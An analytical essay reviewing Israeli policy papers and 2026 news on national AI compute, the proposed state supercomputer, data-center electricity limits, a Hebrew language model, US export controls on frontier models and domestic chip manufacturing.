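All three rankings work in a similar way. Their compilers score each country on many small indicators, average these into larger ones, and average those into a final score. They take internet and electricity figures from the World Bank and supercomputer data from the Top500 list, but rely on their own researchers' judgment for government policy.

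| Index | How it combines scores | Israel's trend | Counted the 2023 principles as national policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | Weighted average, scaled only at the end; favors technical counts | Steady decline | No |
| Oxford Insights | Scales each indicator first, then averages | Stable 2019–2022, down in 2023, sharply up in 2024 | Yes |
| Stanford | Scales each indicator first, then averages | Stable 2020–2023, sharply up in 2024 | Yes |

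The technical measures in the Tortoise index include the number of AI models developed, the number of LinkedIn profiles that mention AI skills, and the popularity of a country's projects on code-sharing sites. Sobelman and Genkin say the index doesn't adjust for population or economic size, so Israel will keep falling unless it spends out of proportion to its size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Singapore has fewer people than Israel and came third in the 2024 index.

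Sobelman and Genkin have a better explanation for Israel's improvement in the other two indices, Oxford's and Stanford's. On the indicators that use outside data, Israel's position was flat. The jump in 2024 came from the indicators that the compilers had researched themselves. Both teams had mistaken the Innovation Ministry's 2023 principles for a national policy, and Sobelman and Genkin conclude that this mistake accounts for the entire improvement.

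If this is right, Israel met one of the committee's goals because of a misreading. Israel had passed the Oxford target before the committee published its report, but the committee apparently had not seen the index's 2024 edition. The State Comptroller's figures for the same index end in 2023, when Israel's ranking was at its lowest, so they omit its later rise.

The authors therefore argue that aiming for a higher ranking can misdirect money. A government can rise in the rankings by publishing policies it never carries out or by promoting its code projects online. They think that opening more government data or finishing flagship public projects would not change Israel's position in the Tortoise or Oxford index, however useful this was to citizens.

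They show convincingly that rankings can mislead, but their claim that the committee would have spent money to raise Israel's ranking is less convincing. By their own count, only two of the committee's seven measurable objectives concerned what they call status symbols, though one of these was the supercomputer, which took most of the budget.

### The 60,000-processor supercomputer

The committee wanted the state to own a machine with about 60,000 processors, for at least 50 research groups and 100 companies. Sobelman and Genkin give the end of 2029 as the deadline, while Globes reported a two-year deadline.

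They do not think the size was extravagant. Sixty thousand processors would rank about 20th among AI supercomputers in 2027. Ben-Israel and Matania had proposed a machine of about that rank for about NIS 1 billion over 2021–2025, and Berry's committee had estimated the cost of a similar one at NIS 2.2 billion. The 1,500 chips of the January paper were enough for 13th place, but on a 2024 list of general supercomputers, so a rank means little without the list and the year. The authors estimate that hardware costs for training models double every nine months, and that NIS 18 billion would not hold 20th place beyond 2028. A machine that the state finished at the end of 2029 would therefore never hold the 20th place it was designed for.

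Their main objections are to the purpose and the owner:

- **Most of the committee's vision doesn't need it.** Better public services and economic growth mostly require running models, which takes much less compute than training them.
- **States and universities rarely build large models.** In the present decade, academic institutions have produced two frontier models, two other large ones and about five foundation models (general models that others adapt). Companies, alone or with partners, have produced dozens. Even China works through commercial partnerships.
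- **The state is slow.** Much smaller Israeli computing projects took years, and by the time they were ready the same money no longer bought enough.

The first point holds for a single use of a model but less well for a whole country's use, because the computing power needed to run models grows with every user and task. The third point is hard to answer because TELEM spent slowly on computing in its first phase.

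The committee argued that the state should own the machine because it had to keep working in a crisis and would hold sensitive data. Ryan Gity, the committee's secretary and one of its members, added a third reason in The Jerusalem Post. Gity wrote that a senior academic in Israel has one or two processors and could get thousands by "crossing the street" to a technology company. The shortage of equipment gives researchers a reason to leave Israel's universities, which have about 120 core AI researchers in total. The University of California, Berkeley, alone has about 70.

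This is strong evidence that universities need more processors, and Sobelman and Genkin agree that they do, but it doesn't show that they need a share of 60,000. If the machine were divided equally among its intended users, each group or company would get about 400 processors. Not all of the committee's supporters wanted the state to take the lead. A managing partner at the investment firm AI10 Ventures, also writing in The Jerusalem Post, wanted the government to order all 60,000 processors within the new directorate's first year, but told it to "let business lead" because ChatGPT had come from a private laboratory.

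### One machine or many

Sobelman and Genkin propose to measure the total compute available in Israel's market, whoever owns it, and to divide the supply by type of user. The universities would run their own national center, at a reported cost of half a billion dollars, and the state would cover any remaining shortage with vouchers for computing time. A small government center would handle citizens' data, and it would not need to be very powerful because it would mostly run existing models. For companies, the state would encourage large American technology firms to build data centers in Israel with local partners, whose staff could keep the centers running if the American firm withdrew.

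The government center addresses the committee's concern about sensitive data, but the private data centers do less to address its concern about a crisis. Although their location in Israel makes them safer from some kinds of disruption than data centers abroad, their owners have contracts with paying customers, and the state would have no right to use the processors unless it had negotiated one beforehand.

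Both papers compare computing power to electricity, but they use the comparison to support different conclusions. The January paper says Israel must specify how much compute it needs, as it does for electricity, and calls for public money to go into a national supercomputer and server farms. The November paper says Israel should not put its compute budget into one machine, just as nobody would put a country's whole electricity budget into one giant power station. The two uses are compatible, since a state can set a total and leave others to supply most of it. The January paper had already mentioned attracting outside investors and securing access to foreign infrastructure.

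Even so, Sobelman and Genkin changed their position. They describe their January recommendation as a supercomputer, and its purpose was to train a frontier model. The comparison with electricity doesn't hold for that purpose. A household can use power from any station on the grid, but the chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly, so 19,200 of them in one place are much more useful for training than the same number scattered among ten operators. By spreading out the supply, Sobelman and Genkin made it cheaper and more flexible but largely gave up the goal of training a frontier model, for which they had calculated it. They also dropped the rankings, which they had used in January as evidence of decline and as a reason to act. Both changes were probably improvements, though the November article presents them as criticism of the committee and not as a revision of Sobelman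 and Genkin's own advice.

### Processors and electricity in 2026

The National AI Directorate raised the committee's figure of 60,000 processors to 100,000. In August 2026, Globes calculated that 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors would cost $13.5 billion, at $135,000 each. Officials were reportedly willing to settle for 3,000 to 6,000 more processors for government and universities, and to encourage private companies to buy the rest. At the same price, those 3,000 to 6,000 would cost roughly $400 million to $800 million. The government was also planning to put its own supercomputer abroad because it could build faster there, which would undercut both of the committee's original reasons for state ownership. On 9 November, according to the Israeli news site Arutz 7, Askal was still presenting 100,000 processors as a national goal, along with 2 gigawatts of power.

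Three weeks later Nvidia announced that four private companies, Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI, would install more than 200,000 of its graphics processors in Israel in phases through 2030. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) estimates that the processors are worth $25–30 billion and would increase the number of AI processors in Israel about twentyfold. It counts "more than 150,000" Blackwell and Rubin processors plus tens of thousands of ordinary ones, so the total may be somewhat smaller than the announced figure suggests. About half of the processors would go to SDS by 2029.

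| Plan | Processors | Buyer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tender, as of January 2025 | About 1,500 | Private winner with state funding | NIS 290 million |
| Sobelman and Genkin's target, January 2025 | About 19,200 | The state was to ensure the supply | About NIS 4 billion |
| Nagel Committee, August 2025 | 60,000 | State | NIS 18 billion |
| Directorate's goal, 2026 | 100,000 | State and private companies | $13.5 billion |
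| Expected state share, August 2026 | 3,000–6,000 | State | About $0.4–0.8 billion |
| Nvidia's partners, November 2026 | Over 200,000 by 2030 | Private companies | $25–30 billion |

The later chips are faster, so the real growth in computing power is larger than the growth in chip counts. Biden's cap would have made the deal impossible, because 200,000 processors would be four times the limit even if each were only as fast as an H200. The deal also refutes the January paper's premise that private investors would not pay for infrastructure, and it supports the November paper's advice to let companies do the buying.

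Electricity may now be harder to obtain than chips, a difficulty Sobelman and Genkin foresaw in January 2025. On 20 July 2026 the Electricity Authority stopped processing grid connections for data centers until 7 December. Globes' *Electricity Authority halts server farm permits* (2026) reports that applications had reached 27,000 megawatts, about three times the country's average consumption. The authority had already committed 1,500 megawatts, which would be 10% of consumption early in the next decade.

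Much of the 27,000 megawatts was speculative. Developers had needed only a plan to apply, and according to Globes' *Data centers construction will resume under strict conditions* (2026), one of them, Mega DC, had requested about 12,000 megawatts. Industry sources said that Mega DC and SDS had expected approval for only a few of their sites.

In October the authority limited each new data center to 200 megawatts and all new ones together to 1,300, according to the Russian-language news site NEWSru.co.il. The combined limit presumably excludes the 1,500 megawatts already committed, since those alone would exceed it. Developers must put up a guarantee of NIS 2 million per megawatt, to discourage them from reserving grid capacity they don't intend to use. The first permits were still months away.

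Nvidia's partners may not have to wait for them. Globes says they need 450 to 500 megawatts, about a third of what the authority had committed before the halt, although it is unclear how much of that is for their sites. Supplying the power will take longer. The first of Israel's next group of gas-fired power stations will not start until 2029, according to Globes' *Nvidia exposes strains on Israel's electricity grid* (2026), and the electric company has been spending less on the grid than its plan requires. Data centers have no tariff of their own, so households will share the cost of the expansion. Some officials also worry that Israel will in effect export its natural gas by burning it to power computers that serve customers abroad.

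The authority has reserved 300 of the 1,300 megawatts for domestic use and will let the rest serve foreign customers. At the rate implied by the Nvidia deal, 300 megawatts would run at least 120,000 processors, more than the Directorate's entire goal. Sobelman and Genkin's measure should also distinguish domestic from foreign use. SDS already leases computing power to Google and Microsoft, and a count of every processor in Israel would include those that Israeli companies and researchers cannot use.

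## Dependence on foreign models, clouds and chips

A processor in Israel is useful to Israelis only if they have the right to use it and a model to run on it. Hadas Lorber, who directs INSS's US-Israel project, addressed this problem in four papers between February and August 2026, one of them written with Ido Ben-David. She first argued for national control of digital infrastructure, but by July she was arguing mainly for guaranteed access to infrastructure owned by others.

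### Digital sovereignty

In February Lorber defined digital sovereignty as a state's ability to control its digital infrastructure, data, core technologies and the rules that govern them, while depending on outsiders as little as possible. A state starts as a user of foreign technology, which is efficient but leaves it exposed. It becomes an owner when it builds infrastructure at home and sets its own standards for security and backup. It becomes a producer when it controls the core technologies, from chips to algorithms.

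Lorber places Israel between a user and an owner of AI infrastructure. Multinational companies largely control Israel's cloud services, AI services, data centers and supply chains, and Israeli law does not treat any of these as critical national infrastructure. Private investors struggle to fund domestic alternatives because the projects cost billions of dollars and pay off slowly. She sees an opportunity in the national supercomputer and the arrival of Nebius, a cloud company. But Nebius is foreign and leases out its processors, so Israel owns this computing capacity only in a loose sense.

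Three of Lorber's five recommendations are part of her call for enabling regulation: joint public and private financing, priority for data centers in electricity planning, and a permanent forum. In the other two, she wants the state to define cloud systems, data centers, AI infrastructure and data as strategic national assets, with numerical targets and a multi-year investment plan, and to build a "sovereign hybrid cloud" that connects government, private and global services under Israeli law, with clear rules for sensitive data.

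The hybrid cloud is the most useful of these for reducing dependence, because it would let the state keep its most sensitive work at home and buy the rest abroad. The three stages are a less useful guide because Israel doesn't fit a single stage. It is already a producer in chip design but mostly a user of advanced models. Lorber also says Israel must move away from foreign infrastructure to remain a technological leader, although it became one while relying on that infrastructure.

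### The case for a national language model

Sobelman and Genkin had applied the idea of digital sovereignty to language models in October 2025, in *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?* They argue as follows:

1. A language model reflects the outlook of its makers, who choose its training data and write its instructions. Most of the easily available data is in English.
2. People and government agencies increasingly get their information through such models.
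3. When a public service runs on a foreign model, citizens' data may leave the country.
4. A model made for Hebrew could do the same work more cheaply and somewhat better.
5. Israel should therefore seriously consider developing one, despite the expense.

The argument about outlook is cultural, and its clearest example is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that follows the official line on the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or refuses to discuss it. DeepSeek is good evidence of what a state can do to a model, but weaker evidence about American models, whose bias comes more from the text their makers could find. The example is also awkward for Sobelman and Genkin, who themselves want a model that would support "Israel's national narratives". Israelis disagree about their history and politics, so someone would have to decide which narratives the model learned. Anyone who disliked the result could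 keep using ChatGPT, so a national model would have most influence where the state chooses the software, as in schools and courts.

The paper's main example of the risk to data comes from the courts. The judiciary planned to give about 900 judges, registrars and assistants a chatbot called Chat ha-Mishpat, built on Google's Gemini, to help them manage cases and prepare for hearings. The chatbot treats each case as a closed system, which reduces the risk of leaks and invented information, and it is about 80% accurate, according to media reports. Sobelman and Genkin warn that using Gemini may mean sending citizens' data abroad.

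Local hosting might solve that problem without a national model. Sobelman and Genkin cite Google Cloud's "Israel Data Boundary", a package for customers who need to keep their data in Israel, but they don't establish whether the courts could use it with Gemini. Even if they could, Google would remain subject to orders from Washington and could still switch off the service.

The argument about cost and quality has the least evidence. Sobelman and Genkin write that processing with Gemini costs at least 25% more than it could with a dedicated national model, so switching would save at least a fifth of the bill. But no such model exists. Their comparison uses price data on Llama 3.3 70B, an American open model, and they have no accuracy figure for a Hebrew model doing court work. The estimate also covers only processing, and savings from 900 users would hardly pay for developing a model.

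*The Token Economy* (Lorber and Ben-David, 2026) supports a better economic argument. AI companies generally charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model processes as one unit. Hebrew needs more tokens than English to express the same idea, partly because of how its words are formed and partly because developers trained most models mainly on English. Israelis therefore pay more for the same work, and a model designed for Hebrew could narrow the difference. Lorber and Ben-David don't propose building one for this reason, and they note that the gap is already shrinking as the technology improves.

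### Adapting an open model

Building a leading model from scratch would be very expensive. Sobelman and Genkin cite estimates that xAI spent a total of $6–9 billion on Grok 4 and Meta at least $850 million on Llama 3.1 405B. It would also take tens of trillions of words of text, and they doubt that so much exists in Hebrew.

Sobelman and Genkin suggest that it would be cheaper to take an open model, which anyone can download, and train it further on Hebrew. DictaLM 2.0 was trained this way on about 50 billion Hebrew words, at most half a percent of what a new model would need. They report that it got better results than much larger models. Its users can run it on their own computers and keep their data in Israel. Sobelman and Genkin write that with more computing power, Israel could do the same with a larger model such as Llama 3.1 405B.

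This route avoids most of the cost and addresses the concern about data, but it does less to address the cultural concern. An adapted model starts with the biases it got from its original developers. Sobelman and Genkin accept that further training adds the biases of the people who do it, though it can sometimes correct the original ones.

The adapted model's abilities would also depend heavily on the open model it is built on. This matters more now than when Sobelman and Genkin wrote that AI was, at least for the time being, incapable of "genuinely original ideas". Mathematical results from 2026 have made that claim outdated. In May, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. In October, Anthropic announced that one of its models had found, without human input, the core algorithm for refuting the exponential time hypothesis,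 a basic assumption of theoretical computer science. Sobelman and Genkin's case for a Hebrew model didn't depend on the limits of AI, but Israel would lose more by having to rely on a weaker model as the best models improve.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models remained available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use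 in cybersecurity, and describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want this to become the long-term default.

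Lorber (2026), in *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that states now have to worry about access sovereignty, the ability to keep reliable and continuous access to the most advanced models. Israel's companies, defense industries and universities increasingly rely on American models. Washington can restrict those models for reasons unrelated to Israel, so being a close ally does not guarantee access. Lorber considers full independence "unrealistic and undesirable". She recommends that Israel negotiate guaranteed access with the US government and the AI companies, and build fallback capacity at home, including computing power and dedicated models for defense, intelligence, government services and Hebrew. A permanent government body would track where Israel depends on foreign AI and plan alternatives.

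Her paper came out on 1 July and described Fable 5 as still restricted, but the government had lifted the controls the day before. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after suspending it. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned first to a group of American organizations, while Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government, including access for foreign partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release after further testing. OpenAI released it to the public the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

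Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on procedures for its current and future models. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

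The episode is strong evidence for Lorber's claim that Israel is vulnerable, because a single order cut off users in allied countries without warning. It is weaker evidence for her claim that access to models is becoming a tool of American foreign policy. The order responded to a specific security concern, American customers lost the models too, and OpenAI's preview was closed to most American companies as well as foreign ones.

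### What guaranteed access would require

A contract with Anthropic would not have protected Israeli users in June, because the company had to obey the order. An agreement with Washington might have protected them, but only if it had exempted Israelis from such orders in advance. Such an exemption would be hard to get, since the US government made no exception even for Anthropic's own foreign employees.

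More processors in Israel would not have restored access either. Israel can run a model on its own machines only if it has a copy, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't distribute copies of their leading models. Fallback capacity therefore has to include an open or Israeli model as well as hardware. This may be the best reason to pursue Sobelman and Genkin's adapted Hebrew model, though they proposed it mainly for other purposes. It would have been of little use in June because Anthropic's older models were still available, but it could keep AI tools running in hospitals and ministries during a longer ban on all American models.

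Lorber and Ben-David expect total use of AI to grow even as each token gets cheaper, because lower prices lead organizations to use AI for more things. An AI agent may also call a model dozens or hundreds of times to finish one task. A fallback large enough for Israel's needs in 2026 would therefore probably be too small a few years later, and the government would have to decide beforehand which services to prioritize.

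The Institute for National Security Studies calls its goal "compute sovereignty", which it defines as secure access to AI resources, including during a crisis or a shortage, not ownership of the whole supply chain. It also describes the target in the government's June 2026 decision more exactly than most news reports did. Within five years, the Israeli economy is to have access to computing power equivalent to about 100,000 AI processors. Under that wording, the government could count processors it doesn't own and perhaps some outside Israel.

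### Should Israel make its own chips?

In *The Next Battle for Artificial Intelligence*, Lorber (2026) considers whether Israel should manufacture advanced chips as well as design them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, where a conflict with China could stop production. Lorber compares six options, which Israel could combine.

| Option | Main attraction | Main cost or weakness |
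|---|---|---|
| A factory for the most advanced chips, run by TSMC or a competitor | Puts designers close to production | Tens of billions of dollars, heavy use of power and water, and a likely target in war |
| Older or specialized chips | Suits defense systems, which need reliable parts for many years | Does not supply the leading AI chips |
| Advanced packaging, which combines several chips in one unit | Uses existing Israeli skills and is easier to enter | Still needs chips from elsewhere |
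| More chip design | Builds on Israel's main strength | Does not secure any manufacturing |
| Supply agreements with other countries | Costs far less than a factory | Partners may not honor them in a crisis |
| Division of labor with the Gulf states | Adds their energy, land and capital | Needs trust and must comply with US export controls |

Lorber argues that a factory would bring economic gains because designers and production engineers would work better side by side. She cites an industry estimate that improving the manufacturing process by a few percent can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, or billions over a factory's life of 15 to 20 years. But the factory would cost tens of billions, so this gain alone would not pay for it. Distance also can't be much of an obstacle, since Nvidia became TSMC's largest customer for AI chips while some of its most important design teams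 were in Israel and the factories were in Taiwan.

Lorber responds to security concerns by arguing that every location has risks, such as earthquakes in Japan and water shortages in Arizona, and that Israel has experience protecting infrastructure from attack. These are fair reasons not to rule Israel out entirely, but they don't show that a factory there would be a good way to secure Israel's own supply, since the same war could stop both imports and local production.

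Lorber's most useful point is that even an undamaged factory in Israel would not guarantee chips for Israelis. A foreign owner would have contracts with customers around the world and be bound by its home country's rules and American export controls. Intel's plant at Kiryat Gat, for example, makes processors for Intel's global business. If the state subsidizes a factory, Lorber argues, it should get specific rights in return, such as a reserved share of production, priority in an emergency and penalties if the owner fails to deliver. The state could also pay for capacity in advance, stockpile critical parts and negotiate a place in American plans for allocating chips during a shortage. Most of these measures would work with factories abroad too, which weakens the case for building one at home.

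The same reasoning applies to data centers. The electricity regulator's decision to reserve 300 megawatts for domestic use is a modest example of what Lorber recommends, because it attaches a condition to something private companies need from the state.

Lorber's recommendations do not follow very closely from this analysis. She concludes that Israel should strengthen design and packaging, expand production of specialized chips, sign supply agreements and study the possibility of an advanced factory. Yet her seven formal recommendations begin by making advanced chip manufacturing a national goal and include incentives for it. None is specifically about packaging or defense chips. The cheaper program in the body of the paper is better supported. For the most advanced AI chips, she thinks supply agreements, partnership with the United States and a range of suppliers may work better than trying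 to be independent.

### The government's plans for a model and a supercomputer

By August 2026 the National AI Directorate had published a call for proposals for an Israeli model. Globes reported that the model would not necessarily be in Hebrew and was intended to prepare Israel in case foreign companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI one day denied Israeli institutions access. The call therefore addressed Lorber's concern about access more than Sobelman and Genkin's concern about culture.

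It had not decided whether to go ahead with the model or who would build it. There were few obvious Israeli candidates. AI21 and other local companies that had developed their own models had suffered setbacks, closed or been sold, and Globes reported that Decart, the most promising of the newer ones, was about to be bought by Anthropic. A foreign company could build the model, but the state would then need its own copy and the right to modify it. Otherwise, it would only have added another foreign supplier.

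Erez Askal, the head of the Directorate, warned at Tel Aviv University's AI Week on 9 November that countries without a plan for controlling AI in their infrastructure would lose much of their sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years, according to the Jerusalem Post. He expects AI to run electricity, water, health care and other services, and i24NEWS quotes him as saying that whoever controls it "will control the switch of states". Walla's *A country that doesn't control its AI doesn't control itself* (2026) describes his plan, which included a national model, as a way to keep electricity, water and hospitals from depending on foreign firms.

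The five-to-seven-year figure is a forecast, and the published accounts of the speech give no basis for it. Askal's concern about essential services is reasonable, but it would justify only a fairly limited program. A water company needs a model that it can keep running if a supplier withdraws. An adapted open model might be good enough, because the company may not need one that can solve open problems in mathematics. Askal also wants to keep working with the leading foreign companies, which is close to Lorber's position.

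The plan to put the state's supercomputer abroad, where the government could build it faster, would increase Israel's dependence on other countries. Globes reported in August that officials in the Prime Minister's Office were still arguing about the location, and that critics objected to relying on another country for an essential government resource. The halt in grid connections in Israel had strengthened the case for building abroad. But Israel already depends on the United States for the chips, and putting the machine abroad would give a second government the power to cut off Israel's access to it.

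The choice could depend on what the machine is for. University researchers who need to train models could probably tolerate an interruption, so a foreign site that opens years earlier may be worth the risk for them. Citizens' records and the systems that run hospitals or the water supply should stay in Israel, on a smaller machine if necessary. In November Askal called for Israel to develop its own data centers to remain independent, which is hard to reconcile with putting its main public computer abroad.
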